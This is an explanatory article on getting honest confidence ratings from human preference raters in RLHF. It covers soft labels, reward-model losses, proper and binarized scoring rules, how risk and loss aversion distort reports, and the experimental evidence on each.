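# Getting honest confidence ratings from human data labelers and preference raters

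## What a confidence rating is and where it enters AI training

A confidence rating is a number, or a step on a verbal scale, that a person labeling data gives to show how likely the label is to be right. In AI development, these people are called raters, and they are paid to sort texts and images into categories or say which of two AI answers is better. Their comparisons are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train one model to predict human preferences and then use its scores to train another. If raters also say how sure they are, developers can treat doubtful judgments differently from firm ones. The ratings are useful for this only if raters have a reason to give them honestly. Since 1950, researchers in meteorology, statistics and economics have designed payment rules that give people such a reason.

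In one rating task, a user has asked a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer A names a likely interaction and advises asking a pharmacist, while answer B calls the combination harmless. The rater picks A and adds "80 percent sure".

### From the rater's number to the trained model

The project first turns the judgment into a training target. A choice of A alone becomes 1, and a choice of B alone becomes 0. If the project uses the confidence rating, the target can instead be a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.8, which is called a soft label.

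The format for recording preferences has had room for a confidence rating since the early days of the method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers recorded each judgment as a distribution over the two clips, with all of the weight on the preferred one, or half on each if the contractor found them equally good. They left out pairs that the contractor could not compare. The format allowed any split, but they used only these three. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) let people enter any value from 0 to 1.

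The next step is the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. To connect scores with choices, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the scores of the two answers are rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(rA - rB))).

The difference rA - rB is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means an even chance that a rater prefers A, a margin of 1.39 means an 80 percent chance, and a margin of 2.94 means 95 percent. Only score differences matter in this model, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, so adding five points to both scores changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo system in chess, which uses the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how often the stronger one wins.

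Training adjusts the reward model so that its predicted probabilities fit the targets. Write P for the predicted probability that the rater prefers A. With the soft label 0.8, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = -0.8 log P - 0.2 log(1 - P).

Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives 0.8/P = 0.2/(1 - P), and hence P = 0.8. The loss for this pair is therefore lowest at a margin of 1.39 and rises if the margin grows further. With a bare choice, the loss is -log P, which keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. One network has to fit many thousands of comparisons at once, so no single pair ends up exactly at its own optimum. Still, the 80 percent rating pushes the network toward a moderate margin between the answers, while a bare choice pushes it toward the widest margin the other data permit.

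Finally, the reward model replaces the human. The AI in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the AI to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with weight β keeps the AI close to its starting point. Under this objective, the ideal solution multiplies the original odds of producing A rather than B by exp(margin/β). If the reward model exactly fits one rater's "80 percent" confidence in A, the margin is 1.39, and with β = 0.5 answer A becomes 16 times as likely relative to B as it was before.

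Each project decides whether to use confidence ratings in training. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces graded comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Human comparisons are also no longer the only training signal, and confidence ratings matter most where no rule-based check of the answer exists. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a system that uses such a check to supply the reward in mathematics, and a reward model trained on human preferences to score answers to general prompts.

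### What the number adds to a bare choice

A choice recorded without a confidence rating doesn't show how sure the rater was. If the rater chose A, the training target is 1 whether they were 55 percent or 99 percent sure.

A project can recover the difference by asking many people. If 80 out of 100 raters choose A, that share can serve as a soft label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the fraction of annotators who preferred an answer this way. But hiring many raters is expensive. If the true share is 0.8, one rater's choice is a draw of 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and it takes 100 raters to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.04. A single rater who could honestly and accurately say "80 percent of people would pick A" would supply the same information. One person is unlikely to be that accurate, but even a rough estimate can carry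 more information than a choice alone.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, formalize this intuition for graded ratings such as "slightly better", which they convert to numbers between 0 and 1. They assume that these numbers are right on average, meaning that for any pair of responses the expected label equals the share of the population that prefers the first. Under this assumption, coarse and fine labels lead to the same reward model when data are unlimited, but with limited data finer labels are provably better because they contain less random noise. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer labels were also more accurate than those trained on binary labels, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data.

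Much depends on this assumption. Random errors in both directions satisfy it because they cancel out. Raters who habitually understate their confidence violate it, and adding more raters with the same habit will not help.

The benefit of confidence ratings depends on how many comparisons are close. In random samples of their preference data, Apple's developers found that human graders disagreed on about 20 to 30 percent, mostly on prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. For that sizeable share of the data, a label of 1 overstates how certain the preference is. Christiano and colleagues had dealt with unreliable judgments by assuming a 10 percent chance that the human answers at random, which caps every predicted probability at 95 percent, whether the pair is easy or hard. A confidence rating would let the allowance for error vary from pair to pair.

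When the rater is an AI, getting a confidence score takes little extra work. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a small language model as the annotator and computes a confidence score directly from the model's output. Human raters' confidence can't be read out this way, so someone has to ask them for it, and they decide what to answer.

### Three ways the number can go wrong

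A rater's beliefs may be badly calibrated. A rater is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often they are right, so about 160 of 200 labels they mark "80 percent" should be correct. If only 130 are, the rater is overconfident, though perhaps sincere. Paying a sincere rater for honesty does not fix this, because they already report what they believe, but a statistical correction may. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) collects a confidence between 0 and 1 with each label, adjusts these numbers with a Bayesian method, and then builds soft labels from them.

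A rater may also report a number that differs from his belief. He may think 80 percent but say 70 because the bonus scheme makes a middling number look safer, because he has misunderstood the scheme, or because he does not want to look arrogant if B turns out to be right. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, found a false-report rate above 40 percent among people who knew the true probability and had clear information about their incentives. The errors leaned toward the middle of the scale (center bias). In ordinary labeling data, false reporting is hard to tell apart from poor calibration. If 80 percent of the labels marked "70 percent" are right, the rater may be underconfident, or may know the exact odds and report a lower number. Experimenters therefore like tasks in which they announce the probability themselves, since they then know roughly what the participant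 believes.

And the question may leave open which event the probability is about. In the medicine example "80 percent sure that A is better" could mean any of the following:

- there is an 80 percent chance that A is factually right about the interaction
- a randomly chosen user would prefer A with probability 80 percent
- an expert reviewer would side with A with probability 80 percent
- the rater would choose A again on eight out of ten days

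An honest, well-calibrated person can assign a different probability to each of these four events. A doctor might be 99 percent sure of the facts and still expect a third of users to prefer the reassuring answer. Calibration also can't be checked unless the event being rated is stated.

Verbal scales also often confuse how sure the rater is with how much better the answer is. If B is a copy of A with one spelling mistake, a rater can be certain that A is better, but only slightly. If A and B give contradictory doses of a drug, one of them is far better, but the rater may have no idea which. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video-generating models, collected 2,696 comparisons from seven annotators and lists "much better", "clearly better" and "slightly better" as confidence levels. The annotators used the three labels very differently, and the differences were independent of which video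 they preferred. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, define the middle of their scale as the case where the rater finds the answers about equal or is unsure which is better. The same rating could therefore describe both the spelling mistake, where the answers are about equal, and the contradictory doses, where the rater is unsure which is better.

Choosing the event that a confidence rating refers to partly means choosing what the reward model is for. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption that the probability in the Bradley-Terry formula represents the preference of a whole population, and that one annotator's label is a random draw from it. Under that assumption, a rater's private certainty about the facts is the wrong quantity to use, however honest it is. Liu and colleagues propose defining the event in the instructions, so that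 "slightly better" means that 75 percent of the population would prefer the answer. This is an improvement, but asking what share of people would prefer an answer is still different from asking how likely a random person is to prefer it. Healy explains in *ExpEcon Methods*, lecture notes on experimental economics, that a person asked for the share has a range of possible values in mind, some more likely than others, while the question about a random person needs only a single probability.

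Calibration has a large literature. AI researchers have studied false reports and unclear events much less, and these are the main subject here.

### A payment rule that makes honesty pay

A flat fee gives the rater no reason to report 80% confidence rather than 60%. Paying more for confidence that proves justified could fix this, but the obvious formula rewards exaggeration. Suppose the rater reports a probability q and receives q dollars if the event happens and 1 - q dollars if it does not. A rater who believes the probability is 0.8 can expect to earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 dollars by reporting 0.8, but 0.80 dollars by reporting 1.

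A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected payment. If every other report gives strictly less, the rule is strictly proper. (Much of the literature works with penalties and looks for the lowest expected score, which comes to the same thing.) Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". His quadratic scoring rule, written as a payment, gives the rater

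- 1 - (1 - q)² if the event happens
- 1 - q² if it does not.

The payment is thus 1 minus the squared gap between the report and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. For a rater with belief p, the average payment is

G(q) = p[1 - (1 - q)²] + (1 - p)[1 - q²].

Its derivative with respect to q is 2p(1 - q) - 2(1 - p)q, which simplifies to 2(p - q). This is positive as long as q is below p and negative once q is above it, so the average payment peaks at q = p and nowhere else. Multiplying out the formula gives the same result in a more telling form:

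G(q) = 1 - p(1 - p) - (q - p)².

The term p(1 - p) depends only on how uncertain the event is, and the rater can do nothing about it. The last term is the price of misreporting. Because it is a square, small departures from the truth cost very little. For a belief of 0.8 the payments, in dollars, look like this:

| Report q | If the event happens | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
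| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

A rater who is 80 percent confident but reports 70 percent gives up one cent out of an expected 84. If the largest possible bonus per item is five cents, the loss is a twentieth of a cent, hardly enough to justify the effort of thinking about it. The same ten-point difference has a large effect on the reward model, lowering its target margin from 1.39 to 0.85.

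Healy shows why no rule that pays in chances of winning a fixed prize can have a sharper peak than the quadratic rule at every belief. For a proper rule, the graph of an honest rater's expected payment against the belief p curves upward, and the more it curves at a given belief, the more a small misreport costs there. Since the chance of winning must stay between 0 and 1, the slope can only run from -1 to 1, so it can rise by at most 2 in total. The quadratic rule spreads this rise evenly across all beliefs. Any other rule that curves more at some beliefs must curve less at others, where its peak is even flatter than the quadratic rule's. The logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the rater gave to the actual outcome, avoids this limit only because its penalties are unlimited, so a rater who says 100 percent and is wrong owes an infinite amount. (The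 logarithmic rule is harmless as a training loss, and it is the loss used to fit the reward model above.) A project that wants misreporting to cost raters more therefore has to multiply every payment by the same factor, which keeps the rule proper.

The proof requires an event that somebody can check, such as "the label matches the expert's answer", rather than just "A is better". It also assumes that the rater cares only about the last column of the table, although the rater actually receives one of the amounts in the two columns before it. A report of 0.8 pays either 96 cents or 36 cents, while a report of 0.5 pays 75 cents either way.

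## How risk aversion distorts reports, and the lottery payment meant to prevent it

Cautious raters may prefer the sure 75 cents, or at least a report closer to the one that guarantees it. Economists describe this caution with a utility function u(x), which measures how much x dollars are worth to a person. A person is risk averse if each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before, so they prefer a sure 50 cents to a 50 percent chance of a dollar. A risk-averse rater chooses the report with the highest expected utility, which under the quadratic rule is closer to 50 percent than the rater's belief.

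### The best report for a cautious rater

Write S1 = 1 - (1 - q)² for the payment if the event happens and S0 = 1 - q² for the payment if it does not. A rater with belief p chooses the report q that maximizes

p u(S1) + (1 - p) u(S0).

A slightly higher report raises S1 at the rate 2(1 - q) and lowers S0 at the rate 2q. At the best report the gain and the loss balance:

p(1 - q) u'(S1) = (1 - p) q u'(S0).

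Here u' is marginal utility, the value of one more cent. Rearranging gives

q/(1 - q) = p/(1 - p) × u'(S1)/u'(S0).

The odds a rater reports equal the odds they believe, multiplied by the marginal utility of money if the event happens and divided by its marginal utility if it doesn't. If an extra cent is worth the same either way, this ratio of utilities is 1 and the report is honest. A risk-averse rater who thinks the event is likely earns more if it happens, so an extra cent is worth less to them in that case. The ratio is then below 1, and they report lower odds than they believe. If they think the event is unlikely, the ratio is above 1 and they report higher odds than they believe.

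Take u(x) = √x, a common textbook example. The ratio becomes √(S0/S1). With a belief of 0.80 the true odds are 4, and the equation holds at q = 0.737, where the ratio is 0.70 and the reported odds are 2.8. Solving it for other beliefs gives these reports:

| Belief | Best report | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.575 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.653 | 4.7 |
| 0.80 | 0.737 | 6.3 |
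| 0.90 | 0.834 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.895 | 5.5 |

Reporting 0.737 instead of 0.80 lowers the rater's payment for a correct label from 96 to 93 cents and raises the payment for a wrong one from 36 to 46 cents. The rater reduces the risk while giving up less than half a cent on average, because the average payment under the quadratic rule changes little near its peak.

Risk aversion also pulls reports toward the middle for utility functions other than the square root and scoring rules other than the quadratic. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, proved that under any smooth, bounded-above proper rule that treats the event and its opposite alike, a risk-averse person's report lies between one half and their belief, and moves closer to one half as risk aversion grows. They also showed that the report still rises with the belief. One rater's reports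 therefore still rank items in order of that rater's confidence, but a 74 from a cautious rater and a 74 from a bold one reflect different beliefs.

Cautious raters shift their reports toward 50 percent only because that report pays the same whether or not the event happens. Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2016), in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, describe the report as a compromise between the rater's belief and the riskless report. A rater who cares only about the worst case ignores their belief and always reports 50 percent. If the project adds 50 cents to the payment whenever the event happens, the rule remains proper, but the two payments are now equal at 25 percent, so cautious raters shift toward 25 percent instead.

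### Larger payments, outside stakes and side bets

Larger payments do not necessarily make reports more accurate. Multiplying all payments by ten leaves √(S0/S1) unchanged, so the square-root rater still reports 0.737. The effect depends on relative risk aversion, meaning how strongly a person dislikes gambling with a given share of the amount. Larger payments push reports further toward the middle if relative risk aversion rises with the amount, and bring them closer to the truth if it falls. Adding a guaranteed payment to the bonus usually helps, because it makes most people less sensitive to small risks. A guaranteed extra dollar moves the square-root rater's report from 0.737 to 0.772, and ten extra dollars move it to 0.796.

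Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested the effect of larger payments in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where a research budget could fund payments that were large relative to local incomes. Their 301 participants, all current or former university students, considered 30 possible outcomes of rolling two ten-sided dice, such as a number between 1 and 25. For each outcome they chose one of 149 pairs of payments computed from the quadratic rule. The instructions did not mention beliefs or probabilities. At the end the experimenter drew one of the 30 outcomes, rolled the dice and paid everyone for that outcome alone. The control group could earn at most 4,000 CFA francs, about 9 dollars. A second group could earn up to ten times as much, slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. A third group saw the same large sums as the second but knew they would receive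 a flat 3,000 francs whatever they chose.

The researchers fitted a curve of reports against true probabilities for each group. Honest reports would give a slope of 1. Where the curve crossed the line for honest reports, its slope was 0.74 in the control group and 0.29 in the group with tenfold pay, so a ten-point change in the true probability moved the tenfold-pay group's reports by only about three points. Larger payments made the reports much worse. For an event with a 90 percent chance, the fitted curves imply a report of about 84 percent with ordinary pay and 67 percent with tenfold pay.

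With hypothetical payments the slope was 0.90, the closest to honest reporting. These reports were also the noisiest. The standard deviation of the errors was 0.133, compared with 0.107 in the control group, and participants more often ranked two events in the wrong order. A bonus therefore biased the answers, while a flat fee made them more careless. A labeling project can average out careless errors if it collects enough answers, but averaging doesn't remove the bias. However, most projects pay far less than a month's salary for a confidence rating, and Armantier and Treich warn that risk aversion may matter less at ordinary laboratory stakes.

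Risk aversion also distorts reports when the rater already has a financial stake in the event. If a correct label earns an accuracy bonus, for example, the rater can insure against missing it by reporting lower confidence, which pays more if the label is wrong. With a one-dollar bonus, the square-root rater with a belief of 0.80 reports 0.68. In the Ouagadougou experiment, one group received an additional 2,000 francs if the event happened, and another received 8,000. Both reported lower probabilities than the control group for likely events, and the group with the larger stake reported the lowest. The theory had predicted an even larger drop.

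Two more groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event, with winning bets paying double or four times the stake. In theory, such a bet can make the report useless, because participants whose beliefs differ within some range would adjust only their bets and all give the same report, which is 50 percent if the bet pays double. In practice, participants hedged only partly, betting heavily on the likely events and reporting lower probabilities for them than the control group did.

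Risk aversion can't explain everything in these data. Participants saw the same ten probabilities as a range of numbers, as a sum of two dice, and as a range that depended on a coin toss. A person who maximizes expected utility should give the same report for a given probability in all three forms. In the control group the slope was 0.74 for the simple ranges, 0.56 for the coin-toss events and 0.49 for the sums. Armantier and Treich suggest that people treat a probability they find hard to calculate as if it were unknown, and dislike betting on it. Participants may also have misjudged the harder events by guessing too close to the middle. On either account, the distortion could be larger for a rater judging whether a medical answer is right, since that probability is harder to work out than the odds of a dice sum.

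### Too many reports of exactly one half

In the smooth curves above, reports move toward 50 percent but equal it only when the belief is 50 percent. In experiments, people report 50 percent far more often than that. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-bayesians*, asked 93 people about events with known probabilities and paid them by the quadratic rule. Honest participants would have reported one half in 5 percent of cases, but they did so in 15.3 percent. These reports are especially unhelpful because people with beliefs of 45, 55 and 60 percent may all give the same number.

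Loss aversion offers an explanation. People often judge a payment against a reference point, such as what they expected to get, and a loss below this point weighs more than an equal gain above it. Suppose that a rater treats the sure 75 cents as the reference point and weighs losses λ times as heavily as gains. A report of 0.5 + d brings a gain of d - d² if the event happens and a loss of d + d² if it does not. For a small step d, moving away from one half is worthwhile only if p is greater than λ(1 - p), or

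p > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 2, the threshold is two thirds. By symmetry, every belief between one third and two thirds leads to a report of exactly 50 percent. Above the threshold, the best report is p/(p + λ(1 - p)), so a belief of 0.80 leads to a report of 0.67. This formula doesn't depend on the size of the payments, so a smaller bonus doesn't reduce the distortion.

If raters weigh losses too heavily, a project can make the losses in its payment rule smaller. In an Amsterdam laboratory, 183 students reported the probability that a random number would fall in a given range, over 20 rounds, one of which counted for payment. A report of 50 percent guaranteed them 12 euros. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, 40 percent of reports were exactly 50, and the average report was 12 points too close to the middle. A second group used a payment table that shrank every loss below 12 euros by a factor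 taken from earlier estimates of loss aversion in the general population. Only 10 percent of their reports were exactly 50, their reports were no longer biased toward the middle, and their average absolute error was 7.9 points, compared with 12.9 under the ordinary rule. A third group received tables fitted to each person's own loss aversion, as measured by a choice among coin-flip bets, and did no better than the second group.

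The adjusted table works well on average, but only for loss-averse people. If the project halves the losses, a rater who weighs gains and losses equally does best by reporting 0.89 when their belief is 0.80. The project has to check whether the adjustment suits a given group of raters.

Offerman and colleagues leave the payments unchanged and correct the reports afterward. Each person first reports on many events whose probabilities the experimenter knows, and the experimenter uses the answers to estimate a curve relating that person's beliefs to their reports. The person then reports on the events of real interest, and the experimenter uses the curve to convert those reports back into beliefs. If someone reports 74 for events with a known chance of 80 percent, a later report of 74 counts as a belief of 80 percent. The events of interest can be quite different from those in the first stage.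 The experiment's instructions give the example of the claim that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861.

The experimenter does not need to know why the reports are distorted to use this method. When the form of a person's risk aversion is known, a formula can replace the curve, as Chambers and colleagues show for two standard families of utility functions. Projects that need only the average belief of a group do not need to measure each person's risk attitude. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller propose an estimator that uses the distribution of risk attitudes in the population instead.

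The correction curve has two weaknesses. Where it is flat, a report can't be converted back into a belief, and a loss-averse rater's curve is flat across the whole middle of the scale. Adding a fixed sum to one of the two payments can fix this by moving the report that pays the same either way. More seriously, the curve may not carry over from dice to labels. In Ouagadougou, the same people's slopes ranged from 0.49 to 0.74 at the same probabilities, depending on how hard the events were to work out. A curve drawn from easy dice questions would therefore undercorrect answers to harder questions.

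### What changes when a rater has hundreds of items

In Ouagadougou, and in the Amsterdam test of the adjusted payment table, a single decision determined the whole bonus. A labeling project can instead spread the bonus over a batch of n items by setting aside B dollars and paying B/n times the quadratic score on each item.

Each item now moves the rater's total by only a small amount, and over such a short stretch the utility curve is almost straight. Let A be the rater's absolute risk aversion, -u''/u', at the level of the total bonus. If the outcomes of the items are independent, the ratio of marginal utilities for any one item is roughly

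1 - A × B(2q - 1)/n,

where 2q - 1 is the difference between S1 and S0. The gap between belief and report is then about

p - q ≈ A × B × p(1 - p)(2p - 1)/n.

For the square-root rater with a one-dollar bonus and a belief of 0.80 on every item, the total settles near 84 cents, where A is about 0.6. The gap is therefore about 5.7/n percentage points, compared with the exact figure of 6.3 points for a single item. It falls to about 0.6 points with 10 items and to 0.06 points with 100, which is far too small to matter for a soft label.

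Laboratory studies usually pay for one or a few decisions drawn at random, so that choices in one round don't affect choices in another. Under this method, adding items doesn't reduce the rater's risk. When one item is drawn from n, each has a 1/n chance of counting and pays the full amount if it does. The rater's expected utility is the average of n separate one-item problems, so the best report for a belief of 0.80 is 0.737 however large n is. Distortions measured this way are therefore a poor guide to the effect of risk aversion under a pooled bonus.

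The calculation assumes that outcomes are independent and that raters care about the total payment. If a rater has misread the guidelines, a whole batch of labels may be wrong together, and in the extreme case where the labels are either all right or all wrong, the best report is 0.737 again. A rater who feels a small loss at every wrong answer, perhaps because the screen shows the payment after each item, faces the single-item choice a hundred times. Armantier and Treich discuss the related result that reports approach the truth as payments shrink toward zero, provided that people add the payment to the money they already have. They point out that a moderate cut in payments can first move reports further from the truth.

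Pooling removes one reason to misreport, but it doesn't give raters any new reason to be careful. Under the quadratic rule, a rater who shifts every report ten points away from their true confidence still loses only 1 percent of the maximum bonus, however many items are in the batch.

### Paying in chances of a prize

Healy traces the other classic remedy to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested paying either very small sums or chances of winning a prize. The binarized scoring rule takes the second course. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, gave it its name and a general form, building on earlier work that had paid people in lottery tickets. For a single probability it runs as follows:

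1. The rater reports a probability q, such as 0.8.
2. The project finds out whether the event happened and computes the squared gap between the report and the outcome. This is 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it did not.
3. A computer draws a number K between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The rater wins a fixed prize if the squared gap is smaller than K, and otherwise gets nothing.

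A rater who reports 0.8 has a 96 percent chance of the prize if the event happens, which is the probability that K exceeds 0.04. If the event does not happen, the chance is 36 percent, the probability that K exceeds 0.64. The lottery replaces each cent paid under the quadratic rule with one percentage point of chance at the prize.

Another version, which a project can explain without a formula, draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happened, the rater wins when the report is higher than at least one of the numbers. If it did not happen, the rater wins when the report is lower than at least one of them. If the report is q, both numbers lie above it with probability (1 - q)², so the rater's chance of winning when the event happens is 1 - (1 - q)². Both lie below it with probability q², so the chance of winning when the event does not happen is 1 - q². These chances are the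 same as in the one-number version.

To see why risk aversion no longer matters, write V(q) for the rater's overall chance of winning. It has the same formula as the average payment G(q) under the quadratic rule, with chances in place of dollars. The expected utility of the report is

V(q) u(prize) + [1 - V(q)] u(nothing) = u(nothing) + V(q)[u(prize) - u(nothing)].

The last bracket is a positive number that the report can't change, so the rater maximizes expected utility by maximizing V(q), which peaks at q = p. The curvature of the utility function doesn't affect the best report because the rater can receive only two possible amounts of money. The square-root rater and the risk-neutral rater therefore both report 0.80.

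Hossain and Okui extend the proof beyond expected utility to any theory in which people prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. For prospect theory, in which people may distort probabilities and judge results as gains or losses, Hossain and Okui also require that losing the lottery bring no gain. With this rule, nobody has to measure a rater's attitude to risk beforehand, as the first stage of the correction-curve method requires.

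The lottery rule does not protect against outside stakes. Suppose again that a correct label earns an accuracy bonus of one dollar, and that the lottery prize is also one dollar. The prize adds √2 - 1 = 0.41 to the square-root rater's utility when the label is right and 1 when it is wrong. Because winning is worth more when the label is wrong, the best report for a belief of 0.80 falls to 0.62, compared with 0.68 under the ordinary quadratic rule with the same maximum payment. A project that pays for both accuracy and confidence on the same item can therefore distort confidence reports more with the lottery than with direct payment.

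### The two chances that people must combine

The proof also assumes that raters combine two kinds of uncertainty into one overall chance of winning. A rater with a belief of 0.80 is unsure whether the label is right, which is a matter of judgment, and whether the computer's draw will be favorable, which has known odds. The formula for V(q) combines these into a single probability, 0.8 × 96 percent + 0.2 × 36 percent = 84 percent. Treating a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery with the same overall chances is called reduction of compound lotteries. Healy calls the narrower form assumed here subjective-objective reduction, because it combines a personal belief with an objective chance.

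Some people may not combine the two. A rater might instead treat the 96 percent and the 36 percent as separate payoffs, one for each outcome, and value further percentage points less and less, just as the square-root rater values further cents. This rater has the original problem with chances instead of money and reports 0.737, so paying in chances achieves nothing. Healy shows that for anyone who violates the assumption that people combine the two, some scaled version of the binarized quadratic rule makes a false report the best one. Price lists, in which a rater compares a bet on the event with a stated chance of the same prize, don't need the assumption.

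Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink reported in 1999 that lottery payments in their experiments did not make people behave as if they were risk neutral, and did worse at this than money. Healy and Kagel conclude in slides on belief elicitation that lottery payments do not work in general but do work for scoring rules, citing Hossain and Okui's experiment for the claim about scoring rules.

### The first tests

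Hossain and Okui recruited 153 students at Hokkaido University. Each student saw the makeup of an urn with 100 balls in three colors and reported the chance that a random draw would, or would not, be a certain color. The correct answer was known because the urn's contents were known. After ten unpaid practice rounds with feedback under both rules, each student completed one paid round under the quadratic rule and one under the binarized rule. The lottery either added 600 yen to a starting sum of 1,000 yen or subtracted 200 yen, and the researchers matched the average payments of the two rules.

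Hossain and Okui compared the reports with the true probabilities and found a slope of 0.84 under the quadratic rule and 0.92 under the binarized rule. The root mean squared error was about 13 points under the quadratic rule and 10 under the binarized rule. (They describe the binarized reports as 8 points closer to the truth, but that figure is the square root of the difference between the two mean squared errors.) Students who had chosen more cautiously in a separate lottery task gave reports closer to the middle under the quadratic rule, but caution made no detectable difference under the binarized rule.

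In a second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated a company's earnings from ten analysts' forecasts. The uncertainty was symmetric around the best estimate, so even a risk-averse person had no reason to misreport under the quadratic rule. The two rules performed equally well, which supports the explanation that risk aversion caused the difference in the urn task.

The Hokkaido result leaves some doubts. Every student learned and practiced both rules, so they may have guessed what the experimenters were comparing. The researchers also excluded about a tenth of the paid reports as missing or abnormal, but found the same pattern under other exclusion criteria. Reports under the binarized rule were better but still not honest; a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they matched the true probabilities on average.

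Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, removed the first two doubts. They compared two groups of 60 participants at the University of Melbourne when each group had seen only one of the rules. The urns held 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 red balls out of 100, and participants could try out reports on an on-screen calculator. They were paid for one randomly chosen decision, and no data were excluded. A later series of choices between a sure sum and a lottery identified 72 of the 120 participants as risk averse.

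Excluding the urn with 50 red balls, risk-averse participants missed the true probability by an average of 15 points under the quadratic rule and 9 points under the binarized rule. The other participants showed no significant difference between the rules. Across all participants, the average errors were 13 and 10 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The lottery therefore helped the group that the theory predicts it should help. Each participant was paid for a single decision, which is the setting where risk aversion has its full effect, so a project that pools its bonus over many independent items has less to gain from the lottery.

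In the same data, reports under the binarized rule were still too close to the middle of the scale. For the four uneven urns, honest reports would average 32.5 points from the middle. Actual reports averaged 24 points away under the binarized rule and 22 under the quadratic rule, and Erkal and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. If participants combined their chances as the proof requires, risk aversion can't explain the remaining bias toward the center. Later experiments examined whether the description of the lottery itself contributes to it.

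## What happened when people were told exactly how the bonus works

A payment rule can only motivate people who know something about it, so experimenters usually explain the rule and often show the chances of winning for each possible report. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that people who saw these numbers under the binarized scoring rule reported less truthfully than those who did not, even though truthful reports gave them the best chance of winning. The experiment changed only what participants knew about the bonus. The finding mattered to economists because many had adopted the rule. Of the 31 papers using it that Danz and colleagues examined, about 70 percent had given participants numerical information about the incentives.

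### Guessing which urn the computer picked

Danz and colleagues divided 299 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh among five versions of the instructions, with about 60 students for each. In every version, the computer rolled a ten-sided die to pick either a red urn or a blue urn, and participants were told which rolls led to which urn. They then clicked on a bar running from 0 to 100 percent to state how likely it was that the computer had picked the red urn. If rolls of 1 to 8 led to the red urn, for example, the honest answer was 80 percent.

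Each person completed ten periods. The stated probability was 50 percent in four periods, 30 or 70 percent in four, and 20 or 80 percent in two. In every period, participants made two more guesses, one after seeing one ball from the chosen urn and another after seeing two. At the end, the computer randomly chose two periods and one guess from each, and each chosen guess could win $8. The average participant earned about $20 in 71 minutes, including $8 for showing up.

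All participants read that they could "secure the largest chance of winning the prize by reporting your most-accurate guess". The full-information group also read how two random numbers decide who wins. As they moved the cursor along the bar, the screen displayed the chance of winning for that report if the urn was red and if it was blue. After each period they learned which urn the computer had picked and what chance of winning each guess had earned. The chances follow the quadratic formula as before, and the last column shows how they change with each step toward the middle:

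| Report | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | red -1, blue +19 |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | red -3, blue +17 |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | red -5, blue +15 |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | red -7, blue +13 |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | red -9, blue +11 |

Suppose a participant knows there is an 80 percent chance that the urn is red and considers reporting 70. Her chance of winning would fall from 96 to 91 percent if the urn is red and rise from 36 to 51 percent if it is blue. Overall, it would drop from 84 to 83 percent, because red is four times as likely as blue. The 5-point loss counts for 0.8 × 5 = 4 points and the 15-point gain for only 0.2 × 15 = 3. Reporting 70 may still look better if she compares only the 5-point loss with the 15-point gain.

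Every step toward the middle of the scale looks attractive in this way, and steps near the ends look most attractive. If a person is 99 percent sure but reports 89, her chance of winning the prize rises from 2 to 21 percent if she is wrong and falls from 99.99 to 98.79 percent if she is right. Overall, this lowers her chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents with an $8 prize.

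### False reports under each version

In the full-information group, 41.5 percent of answers to the first question differed from the stated probability. Few of these false reports were entry mistakes, since they missed by 17 points on average, and 31 percent of all answers were still wrong when Danz and colleagues allowed errors of up to 5 points. Over ten periods, 85 percent of participants gave at least one false report, and the rate of false reports did not fall with practice.

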